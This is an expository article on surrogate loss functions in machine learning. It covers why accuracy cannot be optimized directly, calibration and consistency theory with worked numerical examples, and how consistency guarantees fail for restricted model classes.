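# Surrogate losses and the quantities practitioners want optimized

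## The function that is minimized, the quantity it stands for and the outcome people want

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A simple spam filter may have a few thousand, one for each word it considers, while a large neural network has billions. Training is the search for parameter values that make the model's outputs good, which requires defining "good" as a quantity a computer can calculate. This is usually a loss function, which takes the model's output on an example and the correct answer, and returns a number, by convention zero or more, that grows as the output gets worse.

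The loss that a training program minimizes often differs from the quantity people use to judge the finished model. Statisticians call such a loss a surrogate loss. Engineers train image classifiers to lower a logarithmic score and then report how often the classifier picks the wrong label. They train language models to predict the next fragment of text and then sell them as assistants. The practice is old, and Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, find some type of surrogate in almost any application of machine learning.

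### Loss, risk and gradient descent

Write $w$ for the parameters, $f_w(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, and $\ell(f_w(x), y)$ for the loss when the correct answer is $y$. The population risk is the expected loss over the distribution that the data come from:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(f_w(x), y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute this number in practice, because nobody knows the distribution. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, counts that ignorance among the defining characteristics of the field. What people do have is a sample of $n$ examples, and the average loss over the sample is the empirical risk:

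$$R_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Outside learning theory, "loss function" can mean the empirical risk, according to *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025).

Gradient descent is the standard way to make the empirical risk small. The program computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the risk with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way in the downhill direction:

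$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla R_S(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent uses a randomly chosen example, or a small batch of them, at each step instead of the whole sample, so each step takes far less computation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it the workhorse of machine learning. If the risk is a convex function of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph), any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. Neural networks do not in general give convex problems, so a point with zero gradient can be a maximum or a saddle point. In either case the method uses only local slopes, and the parameters do not change where the slope is zero.

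### Why gradient descent cannot follow accuracy

The 0-1 loss is one for an error and zero otherwise. Its average over a set of examples is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate, so minimizing the average 0-1 loss maximizes accuracy. In practice, engineers mostly use cross-entropy, or log loss, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes as a standard choice for classification. For a classifier that assigns a probability to every class, the cross-entropy on one example is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the true class.

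Suppose a classifier that tells cats from dogs gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 for a picture of a cat. It answers "dog", the more probable class, and is wrong. If a training step raises the probability of "cat" to 0.45, the answer is still "dog", so the 0-1 loss stays at one and accuracy does not change. The log loss, however, falls from $-\ln 0.40 = 0.916$ to $-\ln 0.45 = 0.799$. Its slope with respect to the probability $p$ of "cat" is $-1/p$, or $-2.5$ at 0.40, which gives gradient descent a direction and a magnitude. The 0-1 loss has zero slope everywhere except at 0.50, where it jumps and has no slope.

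Averaging over many examples still leaves the error rate flat almost everywhere. With 1,000 training pictures, it stays constant as the parameters change, except where it jumps by a multiple of 0.001. The error rate over an infinite population can be smooth because the steps blur together, but stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from individual examples, and each contributes a zero. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states that the stochastic gradient method fails "entirely" on this objective.

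A surrogate loss replaces the step with a slope. The best-known surrogate besides cross-entropy is the hinge loss. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a model's score $s$, it equals $\max\{1 - ys,\ 0\}$. It falls linearly until the score is on the correct side by a margin of one, then stays at zero. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers popular before deep learning, minimize this loss.

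The usual recipe, as *Supervised Classification* (2017) presents it, is to pick a convex function that lies above the 0-1 loss everywhere, so that the training error rate cannot exceed the average surrogate loss. For log loss, this depends on the base of the logarithm. The misclassified cat at 0.45 has a loss of 0.799 with natural logarithms, which is below its 0-1 loss of 1, so the bound fails. With base 2, the loss is 1.15 and the bound holds. Even if the bound holds, an average surrogate loss of 0.6 shows only that the classifier errs on at most 60% of the training examples, while random guessing between two classes would err on about half. Practitioners would like a theorem that minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the error rate, and statisticians have one for some surrogates under some conditions.

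Losses with flat regions also occur outside classification. In decision-focused learning, a model predicts quantities such as travel times, and a solver picks the best route given those predictions. The loss that matters is the regret, which is how much worse the chosen route is than the best one in hindsight. A small change in a predicted travel time usually leaves the route unchanged, so the regret has a slope of zero almost everywhere. As in classification, researchers use surrogates instead. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) explains that these are designed to have non-zero gradients while still reflecting the regret. One of the most widely used, SPO+, is also a convex upper bound.

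### Minimizing errors exactly is hard

Some researchers have searched for low-error classifiers directly, without using gradients. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) does so with stochastic coordinate descent, partly because the 0-1 loss is less sensitive to outliers than its convex replacements. However, the paper reports that earlier solvers of this kind did not match the test accuracy of convex solvers on real data.

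A deeper obstacle than the absence of a slope is that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a given data set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly on every data set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even finding a classifier slightly better than guessing can be NP-hard. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* for data with yes-or-no features on which a very simple rule, an "and" of some of the features or their negations, agrees with all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels. On such data, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on a fraction $1/2 + \epsilon$ of the examples. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, for example, a rule that is 99% correct exists, but finding a linear classifier that is 51% correct is intractable in the worst case, even though always giving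 the more common label is at least 50% correct.

The result applies only to the worst case. Feldman and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms exist when the wrong labels are random noise. If some linear classifier makes no errors, the perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, will find one. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), strong NP-hardness results cover only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms that can return something else, the known evidence of hardness rests on cryptographic and average-case assumptions.

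The theorem also limits what surrogates can achieve. A computer can minimize the hinge loss over linear classifiers efficiently. So, unless P = NP, there must be data sets on which some linear classifier is almost perfect but the one with the lowest hinge loss is barely better than guessing. Minimizing the hinge loss is tractable because it is a different problem from minimizing classification errors.

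### Error as a designed cost

The statistical study of error is older than the idea that someone decides how much an error matters. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of the concept, contrasts the astronomers' sense of error, the distance between measurements and an unknown true value, with the sense that machine learning inherited. He traces the statistical use of the word "loss" to Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 that the importance of an error in industrial production can often be expressed in money. Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, then redefined error as the difference between a machine's response and the one its trainers want. Vladimir Vapnik later used loss functions to distinguish learning tasks, with 0-1 loss for pattern recognition, squared loss for regression and log loss for estimating a probability distribution (density estimation).

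It follows from Vapnik's list that whether a loss is a surrogate depends on the task, so one cannot tell from the training code. Log loss is the quantity to be minimized when the task is to estimate probabilities, but the same formula is a surrogate when the task is to get labels right.

### Three roles

A *surrogate loss* is the function whose gradient the training code follows, chosen because the quantity of interest is hard to optimize directly. A *target loss* is the explicitly defined quantity that the surrogate stands for, such as the error rate. The *intended outcome* is what people want from the trained system, which they may never have written down as a function. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the problem of translating what people want into mathematics *specification*. Writing a precise description is fairly easy when the task is to choose the tiles of a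 picture that contain a traffic light, but for many other tasks the nuances of what designers want are hard to express mathematically.

The table shows the roles for three kinds of system. The language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The last row covers reinforcement learning, in which a policy collects rewards. The policy here is a neural network that gives the probability of each possible action or response, and its expected return is the average total reward it collects. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm for raising that return. It uses a "clipped" formula that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy in one update.

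| System | Surrogate loss | Target loss | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Cross-entropy on labelled training images | Error rate on new images | People find the pictures they are looking for |
| Language model | Cross-entropy on the next token of the training text | Error rate on a chosen test, such as questions with known answers | Useful and accurate answers to whatever people ask |
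| Policy trained with PPO | Negative of PPO's clipped objective, on recently sampled responses | Negative of expected return | An assistant that does what its users need |

Even in image classification, the clearest case, the target is a matter of choice. Campolo quotes a well-known report on a network that sorted the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet contest into 1,000 classes, with a top-1 error rate of 37.5% and a top-5 error rate of 17.0%. Top-5 error counts a mistake only when the true label is missing from the network's five best guesses. The choice between these two reasonable measures changes the same network's error rate by more than twenty percentage points.

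The middle column is the least settled one for the language model, because engineers can choose the test after training and different groups choose different tests. Campolo describes a "slippery movement" from predicting the next word to judgments about whether a model understands language. In the PPO row, the problem is further to the right. The reward may come from a network trained to imitate human judgments, so a policy could achieve the highest possible expected return and still disappoint the people who use it. This shortfall is called a Goodhart gap.

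The table also simplifies. Woodworth and colleagues count the training loss as a surrogate for the population loss, so the image classifier's surrogate makes two substitutions. It uses an average over the training images because data on all images isn't available, and it uses cross-entropy because error lacks a usable slope. Proxies can also have practical uses. Engineers train a robot in a simulator when the real one is slow or dangerous to run, and they use synthetic records when privacy law puts the real ones out of reach. Minimizing such a proxy directly can introduce a bias, so Woodworth and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses the proxy to plan each step and a small number of gradients from the real objective to correct the bias.

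"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. A *calibrated surrogate* is a loss whose minimizer, at every input, also gives the best decision under the target loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) uses "calibration" in this sense, as the link between a surrogate and the original task. *Probability calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For example, 80% of the claims a calibrated model makes at 80% confidence are true. A calibrated surrogate doesn't necessarily produce calibrated probabilities. The hinge loss is a calibrated surrogate for the 0-1 loss, but the scores of a model trained on it are not probabilities.

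### Which of them is "the objective"?

The "objective" of training may mean the surrogate, the target or the outcome people want. In optimization, it means the surrogate. The *Optimization and Deep Learning* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning notes that the loss is commonly called the "objective function", but that the goals of optimization and deep learning are fundamentally different. Learning theorists tend to have the target in mind. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, the original loss describes the task, and the surrogate replaces it during training. *The Geometry and Calculus of Losses* (Williamson and Cranko, 2023) also introduces a loss as the means of evaluating a solution's quality. CSET focuses on what the designers would like the system to do.

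The review chapter *Machine Learning* complicates the first usage. It describes researchers designing a loss so that the function that minimizes it has some desired property, and several losses often have the same minimizer. An engineer who would accept any of them can hardly want the particular formula in the code. But the formula still matters, because it determines what each step of training does and no real training run reaches the ideal minimizer.

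Raising the cat's probability from 0.40 to 0.45 is progress if the objective is the cross-entropy, which falls by about 0.12, but not if it is the error rate, which stays the same. If the objective is what the owner of the photographs wanted, the answer depends on whether anyone looks at the probabilities or only at the label.

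## When minimizing a surrogate also minimizes the error rate

In the cat example, the log loss improved while the error rate stayed the same. The two may still reach their lowest values together over a whole training run, and between 2004 and 2007 statisticians worked out when they do. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) credits a 2004 paper by Zhang with perhaps the first bounds that turn a result about the surrogate into a result about the target. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) then established the exact condition for two-class problems and the best possible bound. Steinwart generalized its technique in 2007.

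The theory works with the population risk and lets the classifier be any function of the input, so there is no error from sampling or from a restricted model class. Any remaining excess error comes from minimizing the surrogate instead of the error rate.

### One input at a time

The theory covers margin losses, which depend on the label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) and the score $s$ only through the product $m = ys$. The classifier predicts the sign of $s$, so $m$ is positive when the prediction is correct. One margin loss is the hinge loss, $\max\{1-m, 0\}$. Another is the logistic loss, $\phi(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is the cross-entropy for a model that assigns probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to the label $+1$.

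If any function is allowed, the score at one input does not constrain the score at another, so we can study a single input. Let $\eta$ be the probability that its label is positive. Suppose 60% of the patients with a certain set of test results have a disease. Then $\eta = 0.6$, the best answer is "yes", and it is wrong 40% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier can have.

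The expected surrogate loss at this input is

$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\phi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-s)$$

Write $H(\eta)$ for its lowest value over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ for its lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, counting zero as wrong. Bartlett and colleagues call the loss classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \neq 1/2$. In other words, allowing only scores with the wrong sign must raise the lowest value. At $\eta = 1/2$ both signs are equally good, so the definition requires nothing there.

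For the patients with $\eta = 0.6$, the logistic loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 at a score of 0.405, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6. Among scores without the correct sign, the lowest loss is 0.693, at a score of zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half. The difference is 0.020 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The hinge loss has a minimum of 0.8 at a score of 1, and its lowest value without the correct sign is 1, so the difference is 0.2. Both losses pass at this input, but by very different amounts.

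### The test for convex losses

A convex margin loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, so there is no need to check every $\eta$ separately. This is because the slope of $C_\eta$ at a score of zero equals $(2\eta - 1)\,\phi'(0)$. If $\eta$ exceeds one half and $\phi'(0)$ is negative, this slope is negative, so a small step towards the correct sign lowers the expected loss. By convexity, no score on the wrong side can have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. The hinge loss satisfies the condition despite its corner, because the corner is at a margin of one.

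Minimizing a convex surrogate does not guarantee the lowest error rate if the surrogate has a corner at zero. Suppose an engineer tries to discourage mistakes by making the hinge loss twice as steep on the wrong side: $\phi(m) = \max\{1-2m,\ 1-m,\ 0\}$. This function is convex and lies above the 0-1 loss, so it meets the usual requirements for a surrogate. At $\eta = 0.6$, raising the score from zero lowers the loss on the sick patients at rate 1 and raises it on the healthy ones at rate 2, so the average loss changes at rate $-0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2$. Lowering the score also raises the average loss. The minimum is therefore at a score of exactly zero, which favors neither class, and the same happens for every $\eta$ between one third and two thirds.

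Bartlett and colleagues prove that every calibrated margin loss lies above the 0-1 loss once it is multiplied by a suitable constant, but a surrogate can lie above the 0-1 loss without being calibrated. The upper bound can also remain loose even with perfect training. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) point out in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* that, with a single input, the lowest hinge risk is twice the lowest error rate. For the patients above, the two values are 0.8 and 0.4.

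### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

The way around this is to compare excess risks. A model's excess risk is the amount by which its population risk exceeds the lowest achievable value. Write $R(f)$ for the error rate of a classifier $f$, $R_\phi(f)$ for its surrogate risk, and a star for the lowest value of each. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

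The function $\psi$, which they call the $\psi$-transform, depends only on the surrogate. For a convex calibrated loss it is

$$\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - H\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$$

Here $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two labels. For other losses, one replaces $H^- - H$ with the largest convex function that lies below it.

The proof applies the single-input analysis to each input and then averages. A wrong sign at an input raises the error rate there by exactly $\theta$ and the surrogate risk by at least $\psi(\theta)$. For the patients, answering "no" gives 60% errors instead of 40%. A correct sign adds no error, and its excess surrogate risk cannot be negative. Since $\psi(0) = 0$, $\psi$ of the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk in both cases. Because $\psi$ is convex, $\psi$ of the average excess error is at most the average of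 $\psi$ by Jensen's inequality, which gives the bound.

No better bound holds for all distributions, because for any level of excess error, some distribution and classifier have an excess surrogate risk arbitrarily close to $\psi$ at that level. When the surrogate is calibrated, $\psi$ is positive everywhere except at zero, so driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess error to zero. This property is called Bayes consistency. For margin losses it is equivalent to calibration, so a condition on one input at a time determines whether it holds for every distribution.

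Steinwart's version applies to targets other than two-class error. As Ávila Pires and Szepesvári restate it, the task is to find a calibration function $\delta$ such that, at every input, an excess surrogate loss below $\delta(\varepsilon)$ guarantees an excess target loss below $\varepsilon$. If such a function exists, its inverse converts a bound on the excess surrogate loss into a bound on the excess target loss.

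### The bound for the logistic loss

With the logistic loss, $C_\eta$ is the cross-entropy between the true probability $\eta$ and the model's probability. It is lowest when the two agree, so $H(\eta)$ is the entropy $-\eta\ln\eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$. At a score of zero the loss is $\ln 2$. Substituting $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$ gives

$$\psi(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+\theta)\ln(1+\theta) + (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big] \ge \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

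The inequality holds because $\psi$ and its slope are both zero at $\theta = 0$, while its second derivative, $1/(1-\theta^2)$, is never less than one. (A table by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter version of the same work, lists $\theta^2$ for this loss. That must be a slip, since it would give 1 at $\theta = 1$, where the definition gives $\ln 2 = 0.693$.)

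Suppose a model's log loss is within 0.02 nats of the lowest achievable value. Then its excess error $\theta$ satisfies $\theta^2/2 \le 0.02$, so $\theta$ is at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 0.20$. Using the exact $\psi$ lowers this bound only to 0.199. If the best possible classifier misclassifies 5% of cases, this one is guaranteed to misclassify no more than 25%. To lower the bound to 0.02, the excess log loss would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0002 nats.

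The bound is this loose because some classifiers do have an excess error this large. For example, if every patient in a population has $\eta = 0.6$ and a model gives each of them a probability just below one half, its excess log loss is about 0.020 nats. The model predicts "no" for every patient, so its excess error is 0.20.

Such cases occur only when labels are close to a coin toss. If every input had $\eta$ equal to 0.99 or 0.01, a wrong sign would add at least 0.637 nats of excess surrogate risk on that input. A model with 0.02 nats of excess risk overall could have the wrong sign on at most 3.1% of inputs, and its excess error would also be at most about 0.03. Bartlett and colleagues prove more generally that the bound improves as less probability lies near $\eta = 1/2$. If $\eta$ is always at least a fixed distance from 1/2, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess surrogate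 risk. For tasks on which people agree about nearly every label, the bound of 0.20 is far too pessimistic.

### Why smooth losses give a square root

For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so 0.02 of excess hinge risk guarantees at most 0.02 of excess error. The difference from the logistic loss comes from the shape of the two functions near zero. When $\eta$ is close to one half, the best logistic score is close to zero too, and a second-order expansion gives

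$$C_\eta(s) \approx \phi(0) + \theta\,\phi'(0)\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi''(0)\,s^2$$

for $\eta > 1/2$. Moving from zero to the best score lowers this by $\theta^2\phi'(0)^2 / (2\phi''(0))$. The logistic loss has slope $-1/2$ and curvature $1/4$ at zero, which gives $\theta^2/2$ again. A wrong sign therefore costs an amount proportional to $\theta$ in errors but only to $\theta^2$ in surrogate loss, and solving for the error produces the square root. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero. Its expected value keeps falling at rate $\theta$ until the score reaches one, so the saving is $\theta$.

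Frongillo and Waggoner show that this pattern extends beyond two classes. For any target with finitely many possible predictions, every consistent surrogate that is piecewise linear and convex has a linear bound. For surrogates that are smooth and curved in a suitable sense, no bound can shrink faster than a square root.

The bound converts an excess surrogate risk into an excess error, but how small an excess surrogate risk training can reach also depends on the loss, so the bound alone doesn't justify going back to the hinge loss. With $n$ examples, Frongillo and Waggoner expect an excess surrogate risk of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for piecewise-linear surrogates and $1/n$ for smooth ones. The bound for smooth surrogates takes a square root, so both guarantee an excess error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin, 2014) studied the trade-off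 using a hinge loss with an adjustable amount of rounding at its corner. More rounding weakened the link to the error rate but helped optimization and generalization, and under favourable conditions an intermediate amount did better than $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Are Loss Functions All the Same?* found that the convergence rates for the hinge and logistic losses were practically indistinguishable, and that both were much better than the rate for the squared loss.

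### Linear-core surrogates

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, claim that one need not choose between smoothness and a linear bound. Their idea is to keep the loss straight around zero, where the bound is decided, and curve it further out. The version built from the logistic loss is

$$\bar\phi(m) = \begin{cases} 2\ln(1+e^{-1-m}) + 2 & m < -1 \\ -m + 1 + 2\ln 2 & -1 \le m \le 1 \\ 2\ln(1+e^{1-m}) & m > 1 \end{cases}$$

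The pieces meet with equal slopes, so the function is convex and differentiable everywhere. It is linear between $-1$ and $1$, so moving the score from zero to one lowers the expected loss by $\theta$, as with the hinge loss, and therefore $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta$. For the patients with $\eta = 0.6$, a model that gives a score of zero has an excess of 0.24 under this loss. The excess is 0.04 under a logistic loss doubled to have the same slope at zero.

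The result is consistent with the earlier square-root theorems, which assume curvature at zero. The paper's later discussion correctly attributes the slow rates of ordinary smooth losses to curvature that does not vanish, although its introduction attributes them to "vanishing curvature". Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that in 2025 Cao and colleagues derived a loss of the same form as the binary one, and they describe that loss as a special case of their own family. They claim to be the first to give an explicit formula that extends to many classes and to structured outputs such as sequences of tags.

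The researchers check the rates by computing both excesses exactly for a biased coin, with $\eta$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 above one half. The linear-core losses follow a straight line and the logistic loss follows a square root, as the theorem requires, so the check illustrates the proof more than it tests it. The practical evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the new loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6% after the researchers corrupted the labels. Many labels in this setting are close to coin tosses, so the advantage may be smaller on clean data.

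The linear bound also leaves open how fast the new losses converge as the sample size grows. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues that some surrogates converge faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ relies on strict convexity, which a loss with a straight segment lacks. Smoothness makes the new losses faster to optimize, but it does not by itself give them the $1/n$ statistical rate.

### Does consistency mean a shared objective?

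Bayes consistency means that driving a surrogate such as the log loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. This doesn't show that an engineer who trains on log loss is optimizing accuracy, because consistency holds between too many pairs of objectives to establish that the two in any pair are the same.

Many losses are consistent for accuracy, and the table compares four of them. The optimal scores for the hinge, squared and logistic losses come from ETH Zurich's *Population minimizers of different loss functions*. The last column is in each loss's own units, so it can't be used to rank the losses.

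| Loss $\phi(m)$ | Best score at $\eta = 0.9$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Largest excess error when excess surrogate risk is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, $\max\{1-m,0\}$ | 1 | $\theta$ | 0.02 |
| Squared, $(1-m)^2$ | 0.8 | $\theta^2$ | 0.14 |
| Exponential, $e^{-m}$ | 1.10 | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.20 |
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 2.20 | $\ge \theta^2/2$ | 0.20 |

The four best scores agree only in sign. Models that perfectly minimized these losses would give the same labels, but they would be different functions and would differ in other ways an engineer might care about. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, commenting on support vector machines, mention sparseness as one potentially desirable property of the hinge loss. Telgarsky, Dudík and Schapire (2015), in *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation*, prove in very general settings that minimizing a convex risk selects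 a unique model of the label probabilities. Maximizing accuracy does not, because all probabilities on the correct side of one half are equally accurate.

Away from the optimum, the losses can rank two models differently. For the patients with $\eta = 0.6$, a model that predicts a probability of 0.49 has an excess log loss of 0.024 nats, and a model that predicts 0.95 has an excess of 0.556. The first model has a much lower log loss, but the second is more accurate because it predicts "yes" for these patients and the first predicts "no".

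Minimizing one surrogate can also minimize many different target losses. Suppose that missing a case of the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The clinic should then treat a patient when $9\eta > 1-\eta$, which means when the probability of disease is above 0.1. A model that minimizes log loss outputs $\eta$, so the clinic only has to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. It can adjust the threshold for any other ratio in the same way, without retraining the model. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean squared difference between the model's probability and $\eta$ is at most half the excess log loss, so decisions at any threshold approach the best ones as the excess goes to zero. The hinge loss does not allow this, because its best score is $-1$ both for a patient with $\eta = 0.3$ and for one with $\eta = 0.05$, and no threshold on the score can separate them.

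In *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2018) study a model that predicts a set of labels for each input. They fit it by least squares, which gives every training example a weight that doesn't depend on the target loss. They use the target loss only afterwards, to find the prediction with the lowest weighted loss. The same fitted model can therefore be used for both the Hamming loss, which counts wrong labels, and the F-score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true sets.

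Consistency does not make two losses the same objective. Log loss is consistent with both plain error and error with missed cases weighted nine to one, but minimizing these two errors leads to opposite decisions for the patient with $\eta = 0.3$, so log loss cannot be the same objective as both. Consistency is a relation between two objectives, and it does not determine which of them training has.

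Every piecewise-linear convex surrogate is consistent for some discrete target, but Frongillo and Waggoner note that many are known to be inconsistent for the target their designers had in mind. A proof that a surrogate is consistent may therefore apply to a different target from the one intended.

### The designer's reply

A designer who wants a low error rate may not care that the hinge loss would have done as well, or that a clinic with other costs could have used the same model. She needs a surrogate whose minimum gives her a low error rate. Bartlett and colleagues describe the value of consistency results in much the same way, as reassurance that using a surrogate "does not ultimately hinder the search" for the best classifier.

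For some very rich families of classifiers, minimizing a well-behaved surrogate on the training examples comes with a guarantee about new examples, while minimizing the training error does not. So a designer who wants a low error rate on the population might choose the surrogate even with unlimited computing power.

Including the threshold strengthens the reply. Frongillo and Waggoner define consistency for a surrogate together with a link function, the rule that turns scores into predictions. Log loss is consistent for plain error with a threshold of 0.5, and for the nine-to-one costs with a threshold of 0.1. In the two-class case, specifying the threshold fixes the ratio of costs, which removes most of the one-to-many problem.

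That seems right about the finished system, and it is a good defence of the designer's choice. It is less convincing as an account of what training optimizes, because the threshold does not appear in the gradient and the clinic can change it a year after training has ended. The reply also depends on getting close to the optimum, since a model whose loss is 0.02 nats above the minimum may still be 20 percentage points short of the accuracy the designer wanted. It also requires a model that can represent the best function, which a linear classifier often cannot.

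## Where the consistency guarantee fails

The consistency theorems assume a search over all functions. A real model has a fixed form that ties its scores at different inputs together. This can break the guarantee even in a model with a single weight.

Suppose the model gives an input $x$ the score $f(x) = wx$. In 80% of cases $x = 1$ and the label is $+1$. In the other 20%, $x = 10$ and the label is $-1$. The score has the same sign at both inputs, so any positive $w$ labels everything positive and errs on 20% of cases, while any negative $w$ errs on 80%. The expected logistic loss is

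$$R_\phi(w) = 0.8\ln(1+e^{-w}) + 0.2\ln(1+e^{10w})$$

The average logistic loss has slope $0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 5 = +0.6$ at $w = 0$, so gradient descent from zero makes $w$ negative. The loss is convex, with a minimum of 0.656 nats at about $w = -0.13$, compared with 0.693 at zero. The model with the lowest logistic loss therefore misclassifies 80% of cases, even though the logistic loss is calibrated.

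Switching to another smooth convex loss does not help. For any margin loss $\phi$, the slope at zero is $\phi'(0)(0.8 - 2)$, which is positive for every calibrated convex loss because $\phi'(0) < 0$. A change in $w$ moves the score at $x = 10$ ten times as far as the score at $x = 1$, which matters to the surrogate because it depends on the size of the scores. The error rate depends only on their signs.

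The $\psi$ bound still holds here, but it measures excess risk against the best of all functions, whose risk is zero because $x$ determines the label. At an excess log loss of 0.656 nats, the bound allows an excess error of up to 0.99, so it rules out almost nothing. The shortfall of 60 percentage points against the best available $w$ is a surrogate gap, meaning a shortfall on a written-down target caused by training on a different function. An intercept would remove the gap, since $f(x) = wx + b$ with $w = -1$ and $b = 5$ labels every case correctly.

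### Comparing a model with the best in its class

For a restricted class it is more natural to compare a model with the best model in the same class. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis, develops guarantees of this kind, called $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models that training can choose from. One would hope that a model with the lowest surrogate risk in $\mathcal{H}$ also had the lowest error rate in $\mathcal{H}$. The one-weight example rules that out, so the bounds need a correction term, the minimizability gap:

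$$M_\ell(\mathcal{H}) = \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_x\left[C_\ell(h,x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} C_\ell(h,x)\right]$$

$C_\ell(h,x)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ at input $x$. The first term is the lowest risk that a single model in the class can achieve across all inputs. The second is the risk if the best model in the class could be picked separately for each input. In the example, a large positive $w$ at $x = 1$ and a large negative $w$ at $x = 10$ would bring both losses to zero, so the gap is 0.656 for the logistic loss and 0.2 for the error rate.

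Write $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ and $R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk in the class, and $M$ and $M_\phi$ for the two gaps. The bound is then

$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\phi(h) - R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\phi\big)$$

For the logistic loss, $\Gamma(t)$ is at most $\sqrt{2t}$. For the model with $w = -0.13$, the left side is $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and the right side, computed exactly, is 0.99.

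This is the same 0.99 as before because the class of all $wx$ is "complete", meaning that for either input and any score, some member of the class gives that score at that input. The best loss at each input is therefore the same as for unrestricted functions. The gaps then account for the whole difference between the class and the set of all functions, and the inequality rearranges into the $\psi$ bound. Zhong similarly criticizes a competing bound for cross-entropy, which does not depend on the model class at all.

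Limiting the weights in a class makes the bounds specific to that class. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), Zhong caps the total size of the output weights at $\Lambda$ and each hidden bias at $B$. The hinge-loss bound then divides by $\min\{\Lambda B, 1\}$. If $\Lambda B = 0.5$ and the gaps are zero, an excess hinge risk of 0.02 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.04.

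A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better guarantee. Limiting the single weight to values between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ reduces the logistic gap from 0.656 to 0.080. But it also makes scores at $x = 1$ so small that a wrong sign there can raise the loss by as little as 0.049 nats, even when the label is certain. Because this increase is smaller than the gap, the bound no longer excludes any error rate. The best model in the limited class still errs on 80% of cases.

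The most relevant result for neural networks is Zhong's proof of the square-root bound for cross-entropy with any number of labels. It applies to every class that is complete and treats the labels symmetrically, which includes ordinary networks with unrestricted weights. If the gaps are zero, an excess of 0.02 nats still limits the excess error rate to 20 percentage points when both are measured against the best network of the same architecture. The surrogate gap is zero if some network in the class can label every case correctly with arbitrarily large margins. On real data, though, the gap depends on an unknown distribution, and Zhong describes it as a quantity "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". Zhong also accepts in the thesis that reducing the surrogate risk to the lowest in the class cannot, in general, guarantee the lowest error rate in the class.

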